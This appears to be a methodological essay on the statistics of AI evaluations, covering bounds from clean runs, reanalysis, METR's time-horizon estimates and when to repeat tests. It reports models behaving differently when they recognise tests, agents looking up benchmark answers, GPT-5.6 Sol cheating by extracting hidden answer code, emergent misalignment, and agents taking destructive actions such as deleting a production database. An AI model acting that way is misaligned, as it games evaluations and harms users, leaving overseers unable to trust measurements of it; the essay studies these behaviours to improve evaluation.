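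An evaluator can adjust for a model recognising that it is being tested in the same way as for grader error. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts and never misbehaves on those. The test then registers only a fifth of the harm the same prompts would cause in real use, so the bound from 520 clean responses rises to 2.9%. If the model recognises every prompt, the test gives no bound. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came close to that conclusion about early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model's awareness of being tested was so high that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

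### When the control doesn't resemble the target

The main objection to positive controls is that they may be easier to catch than the model under test. A model that researchers trained to misbehave may do so openly, whereas one that learned to misbehave in ordinary training may do so only in unusual circumstances. Kaur adds that if the target recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the detection rate measured on the control will overstate how often the evaluation would catch the target.

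*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a short project at the UK AI Security Institute, shows both the value of a control and its limits. It used models that other researchers had trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when they believed they were in a test. An excess of type hints reveals awareness that the models' written reasoning doesn't mention, so it can be used to check monitors that read only the reasoning. But a deliberately trained habit may not resemble awareness that arises without such training.

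If a test misses an obvious control, there is little reason to trust its null result on a subtle case, but catching the control shows only that the test can detect similar cases. Several controls, from blatant to subtle, are therefore more useful than one, and the lowest detection rate among them is the safest to use.

The evaluator can also state the bound conditionally. If the test registers at least a share *d* of the harmful responses that the model would give to the same prompts in use, a clean run on 520 independent prompts bounds the harm rate for those prompts at 0.57% / *d*:

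| Assumed detection rate | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57% |
| 70% | 0.82% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.7% |

With a decision value of 1%, the tipping point is a detection rate of 57%. Reviewers then only have to agree on whether the test would register at least 57% of the harm, even if the control is an imperfect stand-in for the target. If the test detected 90% of the control cases, the conclusion would fail only if the target were much harder to detect. If nobody can defend a minimum detection rate, the clean run gives no bound, and neither would a larger run of the same test.

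## When reanalysing existing data is enough

Sometimes a test can detect the effect, but its results don't rule out the decision value. Before collecting more data, an evaluator can check whether a better analysis of the existing data would answer the question. This can work if the evaluator saved the result for each item or the full transcripts, and if the uncertainty comes from the original analysis.

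The run of 100 harmless responses doesn't meet the last condition, because every response has the same score, so the individual scores add no information to the total. The comparison of two models on 1,000 questions did meet it, because pairing the results by question used information that isn't in the totals.

Reanalysis cannot add observations. If a new analysis gives a narrower interval, the extra precision must come either from recorded information that the old analysis ignored or from a new assumption, which the evaluator has to defend.

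### Corrected intervals and mixed models

Some reanalyses only correct an interval that someone calculated for the wrong quantity. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology is below 83%. The model answers 200 questions ten times each. It always gets 120 of them right and has an even chance on each of the other 80, and its overall score is 80%.

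| How the analyst treats the 2,000 answers | 95% interval | Is 83% excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| As 2,000 independent answers | 78.2% to 81.8% | Yes |
| As ten answers to each of these 200 questions (benchmark accuracy) | 78.6% to 81.4% | Yes |
| As ten answers to each of 200 questions from a larger population (generalized accuracy) | 76.3% to 83.7% | No |

Treating the answers as independent makes the interval slightly too wide for benchmark accuracy and only about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy. If the developer cares about biology questions in general, the correct analysis shows that a question that seemed settled is still open.

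A mixed model can extract more from the same records. In a simple version, each language model *j* has an ability *a* and each question *i* has a difficulty *d*, and the chance *p* of a right answer follows:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *aⱼ* − *dᵢ*

The analyst assumes that question difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread along with the models' abilities. Results from all the language models help show which questions are hard. The analyst needs a score for every question, and repeated answers to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

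In NIST's study of 22 language models, the mixed model and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. They were narrower partly because of the mixed model's assumptions, and NIST claims this benefit only when the statistical model is "well specified". An analyst can check some of the assumptions against the data. The estimates of question difficulty can also help identify faulty questions, such as one that strong language models fail and weak ones pass.

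Mixed models are less useful for rare harms. If no response is harmful, the data contain no variation to divide between prompts and repeated responses, so any estimate of the split comes from the analyst's assumptions.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who makes many comparisons will probably find some "significant" differences by chance. With 36 independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 84%. Holm's procedure, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35, and so on. If an adjusted p-value is lower than the one before it, the procedure raises it to match.

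In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied this correction to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, eight of which are neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction.

Taken alone, each of these three gaps has a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, but the correction raises all three to 0.065, so they narrowly miss significance. Chandrahas had only the models' overall scores, so he couldn't pair their answers, and he describes three as the maximum number of gaps that could fail to reach significance. If the models' results had a correlation of just 0.2 across questions, all three gaps would probably be significant even after the correction. The records needed to check this are not public.

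A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report. But in safety work, the correction can make harm easier to miss. Suppose a developer compares two models on 20 kinds of harm, and the new model is worse on one kind, with a p-value of 0.01. If that is the smallest of the 20 p-values, Holm's procedure raises it to 0.2, and the developer can report that the new model is not significantly worse on any of them.

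A developer who wants to clear a model on all 20 harms should correct the upper bounds instead. If the model has no failures on 520 independent prompts for each harm, each separate 95% upper bound is 0.57%. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, the developer can allow each one an error rate of 0.25%, which raises each bound to 1.15%. The results then no longer exclude a decision value of 1%.

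### Rescoring saved transcripts

Saved transcripts let an evaluator change the grading without running the model again. This is especially useful for agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks), because a pass or fail reveals little about how an agent got its result. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) project saved 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks and used automated analysis to look for problems in them. Its findings show which problems rescoring can fix.

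Some agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. An evaluator can rescore those runs as failures, though the transcripts don't show whether the agents could have solved the tasks without looking up the answers. Other agents took actions that would be catastrophic in a real product, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. An evaluator can count these actions in the existing transcripts even if the original score ignored them.

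The project also found a major bug in the scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, after it had already spent a significant amount on the runs. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. If a bug changes what an agent sees or does, the evaluator has to run the affected tasks again, because rescoring the old runs can't show how the agent would have behaved without the bug.

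*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even well-built benchmarks need this work, because careful evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. It also argues that automated log analysis is worthwhile even if it has the same weaknesses as the evaluations it checks. That seems right, but the program that reads the transcripts is another grader, so it needs its own positive control.

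### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group, publishes a widely cited measure of AI progress whose modelling and scoring have both been re-examined. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work on its own.

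METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

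Probability of success = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)^β]

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it resamples the families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve.

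If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, close to the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 98% for one-minute tasks and 82% for one-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 10 minutes here.

### Changes to the model behind the horizon

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's software made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later that month, METR (2026) published a study of other modelling choices that seemed about as reasonable as its own. Fitting different curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

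The shape of the curve matters because failures on easy tasks can change the estimate for hard ones. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit those failures. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

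These are some of the estimates for Opus 4.6. The common-slope figure is calculated from a percentage change that METR reports.

| Analysis of the same runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope (β) for all AI models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has not made public | 7 h 11 min |
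| Only non-public tasks, with the same adjustment for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment for errors in the human times is very uncertain. METR added more noise to the times, saw how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The drop when METR excluded public tasks came almost entirely from five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

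*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the standard method's 95% confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. All five estimates fall inside it, so the modelling choices matter less than they first seem to. Suppose a decision depends on whether the horizon is over two hours. The standard interval is entirely above that value. If the lowest estimate in the table had an interval that reached proportionally as far down, that interval would begin at about 2 hours 10 minutes, so the conclusion that the horizon is over two hours would still hold.

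If the decision value is eight hours, the estimates fall on both sides of it. But the standard interval already included eight hours, so the data were already too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below it. If the decision value is 40 hours, every estimate in the table is well below it, but the standard interval extends to 66 hours, so agreement among the estimates doesn't rule out a true value that high.

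The rate of progress seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's alternatives lowered them. An AI system wrote nearly all of the code, and ErnestScribbler says that one possible bias, stronger people attempting the harder tasks, could still change the doubling time.

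Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, but their reanalysis changes how to interpret it. They allow the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI to curve, rather than assuming a straight line. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

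### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the analysis made a much larger difference. The model cheated in more of its runs than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

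| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting runs with cheating as failures measures how often the model passes within the rules, given how often it breaks them. Counting them as successes measures how often it passes by any means. Discarding them would show what the model could do honestly only if, without cheating, it would have done about as well in those runs as it did in the rest. METR found that discarding them left no data on several informative long tasks.

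For a question about dangerous capability, an evaluator usually wants to know what the model could have done without cheating. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task, with one honest success, two honest failures and three cases of cheating. Its success rate is 17% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 33% if they discard those runs and 67% if they count cheating as success. Without cheating, the model might have succeeded in none of those three attempts or in all of them. The evaluator can use the transcripts to identify the cheating, but not to work out how honest attempts would have gone.

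The effect on the model's ranking is just as large. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

The existing data can still answer some questions. They show that the horizon is longer than four hours, because both of METR's intervals exclude that value and counting cheating as success only raises the estimate. But if the decision value is 50 hours, the answer depends on how cheating runs are treated. The standard rule puts the horizon below 50 hours, discarding the cheating runs doesn't settle the question, and counting them as successes puts the estimate far above 50 hours. In the modelling of Opus 4.6, by contrast, the alternatives all stayed within an interval that was already wide.

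METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be correct, but METR based it on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time-horizon test. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

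METR has since updated its methods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results, published in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks can improve later measurements, but they don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would have performed in the June runs if it had worked honestly.

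### Choosing an analysis after seeing the result

Someone who already knows the results can usually find a respectable reason for the analysis they prefer. For example, they could argue that Opus 4.6's horizon is under eight hours by using only the non-public tasks, since the public ones might have been in its training data, or that it is over eight hours by using METR's standard method. Both analyses are defensible, but choosing one for its result makes the stated error rate meaningless. If an evaluator ran five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model, and reported the most favourable one, the chance of a false clearance would be 23%. Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

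Fixing the analysis in advance prevents this. METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody can accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour result to make the model look weak. But a rule fixed in advance can still measure the wrong quantity, as this one does if the question is what the model could do without cheating.

An evaluator with existing data can report every defensible analysis and check whether all of them exclude the decision value. If at least one analysis is valid and has a 5% error rate, the chance that they all wrongly exclude the decision value is at most 5%, because the valid one would have to be wrong too. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of analyses. However, this approach has lower power, since one imprecise analysis can prevent a conclusion.

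The weakness of this approach is that the evaluator chooses which analyses to include. A developer could list ten slightly different curves that all suggest the model is safe and omit the scoring rule that suggests it isn't. It is therefore better for someone who hasn't seen the results to draw up the list. Readers should look at which choices the list varies, not how many analyses it contains, because agreement among ten similar curves doesn't outweigh a different result from one defensible scoring rule.

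An evaluator can also drop an analysis for reasons unrelated to its conclusion, such as poor predictions on held-out data. METR compared its curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the AI model's results on that family. The version with one slope for all AI models predicted best, which is a reason to prefer it whichever side of the decision value its estimate falls on. Nguyen and Fithian also judged their models on held-out data.

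How to score cheating depends on the safety question. Evaluators can't choose a scoring rule by checking how well the curve predicts the results, because each rule changes those results. If the question is what GPT-5.6 Sol could do without cheating, they need new runs in which the model attempts the tasks honestly. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators may be able to get such runs without writing new tasks.

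## When repeating the test is the right first step

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed new runs because analyzing the old ones could not show how honest attempts would have gone. New runs of an existing test usually cost less than a new test, since the tasks and the grader already exist. An evaluator has good reason to start with new runs in four situations.

One reason to repeat a test is that it is sound but its interval includes the decision value. In the 969-question comparison, the estimated difference was 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.1, so a 3-point difference remained possible. More data from the same procedure could narrow the interval enough to answer the question.

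Repeating a test won't help if its procedure can't detect the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on bad data made eight open-weight models misbehave more generally. The increase was about 0.22 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. But the fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains only some parts of a model, and in Qwen3.8-27B it left one of the main pathways untouched in 48 of 64 layers. The near-zero result may therefore be due to the fine-tuning method rather than the model. Repeating the test would probably give another figure near zero, without showing which explanation is right.

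Repeating the test is also the right first step when a surprising result rests on one run or one set of materials. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that misbehave after seeing harmful examples in their prompt. The effect almost disappeared when the examples appeared as documents instead of demonstrations, but the original experiments used a single set of eight examples. When the experiment was repeated with ten new sets for each of two subjects, the difference between the two formats was 30.0 percentage points for finance (95% interval 19.8 to 41.1) and 31.6 for sports (22.0 to 41.6), so the finding held. The intervals are about three times as wide as they would be if all 640 outputs per condition were independent, and a single set of examples could not have revealed most of that uncertainty.

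The third situation is when records of the original test are missing, because an outsider can run the test again and save every response. Such records let researchers study question difficulty, robustness and change over time, among other things, according to *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a common format and public repository for evaluation results.

Finally, the model may have changed since the test. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) turned 96 reported incidents, such as a coding agent deleting a company's production database, into 108 offline tests that developers can rerun before each release. Nearly all have a control version that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. After testing five models, they tested a later one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of its sessions with the hazard present (95% interval 9% to 18%). The earlier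 models' rates ranged from 15% to 35% on the same tests, so the rerun doesn't show that the new model is safer than the best of them. The rerun also covers only 63 tests, because a safety filter returned empty replies on 30 and a setup error removed 15. Still, a rerun costs between $0.54 and $47 per model, so cost is little reason to rely on an older model's result.

### A safety finding repeated on twelve models

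Emergent misalignment, which Nadaf also studied, became widely known in 2025 through models trained to write insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models and trained all but one of them twice, using a different random seed each time to vary the random choices made during training. The study subtracted the alignment score of the model trained on insecure code from that of a model trained on secure code, so a positive difference means that insecure code reduced alignment.

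Two models showed the effect in both runs, three in only one run and six in neither. The last model had a single run, which showed no effect. These are five of the results:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Study's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Effect |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Effect |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
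| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (p = 0.287) | +0.18 (p = 0.387) | No effect |

The verdicts depend on which runs were significant, but a reader can recover approximate standard errors from the p-values and compare the runs directly. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the standard errors are about 1.1 and 0.9, so the gap of 0.95 between the runs could easily arise by chance, and the label "inconsistent" is misleading. Averaging the runs gives an effect of about 1.9, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.2 if the seeds add no further variation.

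The two runs of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct differ much more, by 0.70, or about 2.8 standard errors. There is only about a 5% chance that any of 11 pairs would differ that much through ordinary sampling. The seed probably matters for this model, in which case the interval from either run alone is too narrow.

Each run for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct excludes effects above about 0.6, so the data rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen3-235B. The verdict "no effect" doesn't convey this.

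### How large the repeat should be

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a difference takes about four times as many questions, while halving the upper bound on the failure rate from a run with no failures takes about twice as many prompts.

| Amount of data | Interval for a difference (969 questions at first) | Bound from a clean run (520 prompts at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | ±2.1 points | 0.57% |
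| 4 times | ±1.0 | 0.14% |
| 10 times | ±0.66 | 0.058% |
| 100 times | ±0.21 | 0.0058% |

Lakens's *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example of the square-root rule. Researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes changes people's mood by less than half a point on a rating scale. With 15 people per group, the difference is −0.32 and its standard error is 0.39, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the standard error falls to 0.11 and the 90% interval just fits inside the half-point margin. A real repeat would give a different estimate, so the evaluator has to allow for chance when choosing the sample size.

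To rule out a difference of Δ, the evaluator can use the original number of questions *n₁* and standard error *s₁*:

*n₂* = *n₁* × [2.49 × *s₁* / (Δ − *δ*)]²

Here *n₂* is the size of the repeat and *δ* is the true difference the evaluator expects. The 2.49 is 1.645 (for a one-sided test at the 5% level) plus 0.84 (for 80% power). For the 969-question comparison and a 3-point decision value, the repeat needs about 760 questions if the true difference is zero, 1,720 if it is 1 point and 6,870 if it is 2 points. If the true difference is 3 points, no repeat of any size can reliably rule out a 3-point difference.

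For a rare harm, the evaluator also has to decide how many harmful responses to allow in the repeat. Suppose the decision value is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. A run of 2,995 independent prompts excludes the decision value only if it produces no harmful responses, which has a 74% chance of happening. A run of about 4,740 prompts can include one harmful response and still exclude the decision value, which raises the chance of excluding it to 92%. Wang and colleagues had far less data, and their upper limits on the harm rate were about 20% for 15 sessions with no harm and 11% for 30. The 15 sessions were three from each of five models, and three sessions with no harm exclude only rates above 63% for any one model.

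One inexpensive way to get more data is to give the model the same prompts many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) contrasts this with a benchmark that takes one or three samples per prompt, and notes that the evaluator controls the cost by choosing the number of samples. But the number of prompts still limits the precision.

An evaluator can sometimes add the repeat to the original data. If 520 prompts produced no harmful responses and another 2,475 also produce none, they can be treated as a single run of 2,995, provided that any harmful response would have counted as a failure. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 still has only a 5% chance of passing the combined run. For comparisons, stopping when the result is convenient raises the error rate, so the repeat should be analyzed separately unless the original plan allowed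 for a second stage.

### Small telescopes

Researchers who repeat a study often choose their sample size by assuming that the original estimate is correct. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, explains why this makes repeats too small. Journals favour significant results, and overestimates are more likely to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and each group has 20 people, published estimates average 0.78. When the original studies have 50% power, repeats designed for 80% power have only 51%. A developer who publishes only the most striking of many evaluation results creates the same bias.

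The estimate is also noisy. According to a later post on Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn's post appeared, estimating an effect size precisely requires around 3,000 people per group.

Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) proposed instead testing whether the repeat rules out an effect as large as the one that would have given the original study 33% power. If it does, the original study was too small to be good evidence for any smaller effect that may exist. Similarly, if an astronomer reports a planet that a larger telescope can't find, there might still be a planet, but it would be too faint for the astronomer's telescope to have detected.

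For example, suppose a study of 200 questions finds that a new system prompt makes a model give flattering but false answers 6 points more often. If the questions vary as much as in the 969-question comparison, the standard error is 2.4 points and the p-value is 0.011. The original study had 33% power to detect an effect of 3.6 points, or 1.52 standard errors (1.96 − 0.44).

Simonsohn advises making the repeat 2.5 times as large as the original, here 500 questions. Its standard error is then 1.5 points, and it rules out 3.6 points if its estimate is below about 1.1. If the system prompt really has no effect, this has a 78% chance of happening by the normal approximation, close to the 80% that Simonsohn gives. With only 200 questions, the chance would be 45%. The possible outcomes include these:

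| Questions in the repeat | Estimate | Significantly above zero? | Rules out 3.6 points? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.0 | Yes | No | Supports the original finding |
| 500 | 2.5 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 500 | 0.5 | No | Yes | Any effect was too small for the original study to detect reliably |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes | Real effect, but too small for the original study to detect reliably |

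A researcher who looked only at significance would treat estimates of 2.5 and 0.5 as the same failure. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* counts a repeat as support for the original only if the effect is both significant and large enough for the original study to have detected. The 1.8-point estimate is significant but too small to meet the second condition.

The 33% is a convention, and it measures the quality of the original study, not the importance of the effect. If 2 extra points of flattering falsehoods would change a release decision, the repeat needs to be large enough to rule out an increase of 2 points, not just 3.6. That takes about 1,720 questions if there is no true effect.

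### Whether the repeat is worth its cost

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. By this definition, a repeat test has zero value if every possible result would lead to the same decision, however precise the test is.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that responds harmfully to either 1 in 1,000 prompts, which is unacceptable, or 1 in 10,000, which is acceptable. Releasing an unacceptable model would cost $10 million, and needlessly delaying an acceptable one would cost $1 million. The developer could first test the model on 2,995 prompts. The chance of seeing no harmful responses is 5% if the model is unacceptable and 74% if it is acceptable.

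If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is unacceptable, the expected cost is $2 million for releasing it now and $800,000 for delaying it, so the developer would delay. With the repeat, the developer would release after a clean run and delay otherwise. The expected cost is then about $100,000 from bad releases (20% × 5% × $10 million) plus $210,000 from needless delays (80% × 26% × $1 million). The repeat saves roughly $490,000, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

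| Prior probability that the model is unacceptable | Decision without the repeat | After a clean run | After any harmful response | Value of the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | Release | Release | $0 |
| 5% | Release | Release | Delay | $230,000 |
| 20% | Delay | Release | Delay | $490,000 |
| 50% | Delay | Release | Delay | $120,000 |
| 70% | Delay | Delay | Delay | $0 |

The zero in the 1% row comes from reducing the result to pass or fail. One or two harmful responses wouldn't change the decision, but three or more would make delay cheaper, so the repeat would be worth about $54,000 to a developer who used the count. At 70%, delay is cheaper even after a clean run, so the repeat is worth nothing whether or not the developer uses the count.

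The calculation also assumes that someone will act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's deployment, argues that an evaluation has value only if a repair depends on it. Findings arrived every two weeks, but the firm changed its production system only three times in five months. Repairs were probably scarcer than information, although the firm may have bundled many changes into each release. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before developing it, and the same advice applies before repeating one.

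Repeating a test can impose burdens beyond computing time. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) includes among an evaluation's burdens access to sensitive parts of a model, disruption to its deployment, and the work of developing methods and datasets. If two evaluations are about equally informative, the paper considers only the less burdensome one necessary. This often favours a repeat over a new design, but only if the repeat can reach the decision value.

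### What has to stay the same

To compare a repeat with the original, the evaluator has to keep the procedure fixed. That includes the wording of the prompts, the sampling settings, the grader and the elicitation (the tools, number of attempts and other help the model gets). For agents, it also includes the scaffold. *Every Eval Ever* found that the choice of scaffold, running time and cost significantly affected the conclusions to draw from agent evaluations.

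Whether to reuse the same questions depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator checking whether a patch still blocks 50 known attacks should reuse those attacks. An evaluator who wants to generalise to similar questions should select new ones the same way the originals were selected, which also reduces the risk that the model has memorised the answers.

A changed grader is easy to overlook because a company can update a hosted model without the evaluator changing any code. When Zhang and Yang replaced one version of Mistral with the next, the new grader gave 93% of research proposals the same score. If the old grader is no longer available, the evaluator should have the new one grade the original transcripts as well. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the tested model or the grader.

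Repeating a test unchanged can also repeat a fault in it. In 51 of the tests by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm in the main runs. Older or weaker models did cause harm on 23 of these without any change to the test, so those tests could detect it. Another 16 produced harm only in later rounds, when the researchers made changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing product feature. Repeating those 16 unchanged would probably have produced more null results.

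### METR's developer experiment

METR's study of how AI affects programmers' productivity shows how a repeat can fail even when the written procedure hardly changes. The original study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned each programming task to be done with or without AI. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

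Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. This was a surprising result from one group of people, and the tools soon improved, so there were two good reasons to repeat the study. METR began doing so in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 from the original study and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time that tasks took with AI:

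| Developers | Estimated change in time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the repeat include zero, so neither group shows a clear speed-up. But the evidence that the effect changed is stronger. If the estimates were independent and unbiased, the ratio of time with AI to time without it would have fallen by about 31% between the original study and the returning developers' results, with an interval from 5% to 50%. (They aren't fully independent, because the same 10 people took part in both.)

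The larger problem was bias. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. So the experiment was missing the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

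The original study had some selection too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also understate how much AI helped, and part of the difference between the studies could come from a change in the amount of selection.

The repeat had other faults. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task took. For some, the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they were allowed to use AI.

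METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Repeating the study with four times as many tasks would halve the width of the confidence intervals, but the evidence would still be weak because developers would still withhold the tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Reanalysis can't recover those tasks either. A later analysis of the public data estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. It reached an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The 20% figure depends mostly on those assumptions, since the records don't show whether AI would have saved 10% or 90% of the time on a task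 that nobody submitted.

A tipping-point calculation can still show how much work would have to be missing for the overall saving to reach the decision value. Suppose that value is a twofold speed-up, or 50% less time per task, and AI would have saved 90% of the time on the withheld tasks. If the new developers' estimate is right for the tasks they submitted, the withheld tasks would have to make up 53% of their working time. For the returning developers the share is 44%, or 23% if their true saving on submitted tasks was 38%, the high end of the interval. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, which makes a twofold speed-up unlikely for the new developers who took part. But METR didn't measure the share of working time that was missing, and the calculation doesn't cover developers who stayed out altogether.

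METR listed six other ways to study the question, each with its own difficulty:

| Alternative | What it could improve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More developers might accept working without AI | Expensive, and a short period may not be typical |
| Data on how developers already use AI | Nobody has to give up AI | Doesn't show how long the work would have taken without it |
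| Questionnaires, along with studies of how people spend their time | Cheap and broad | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Fixed tasks, done with or without AI | Developers can't withhold tasks | The tasks may not resemble their own work |
| Evaluations of agents working alone | No developers needed | Measures the agent's ability, not a developer's productivity |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Reduces the selection of tasks | More developers may refuse, and power is lower |

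The shorter experiments come closest to a repeat, because developers could still choose their own tasks and METR could still randomise them. The other five change what the study measures or how it measures it.

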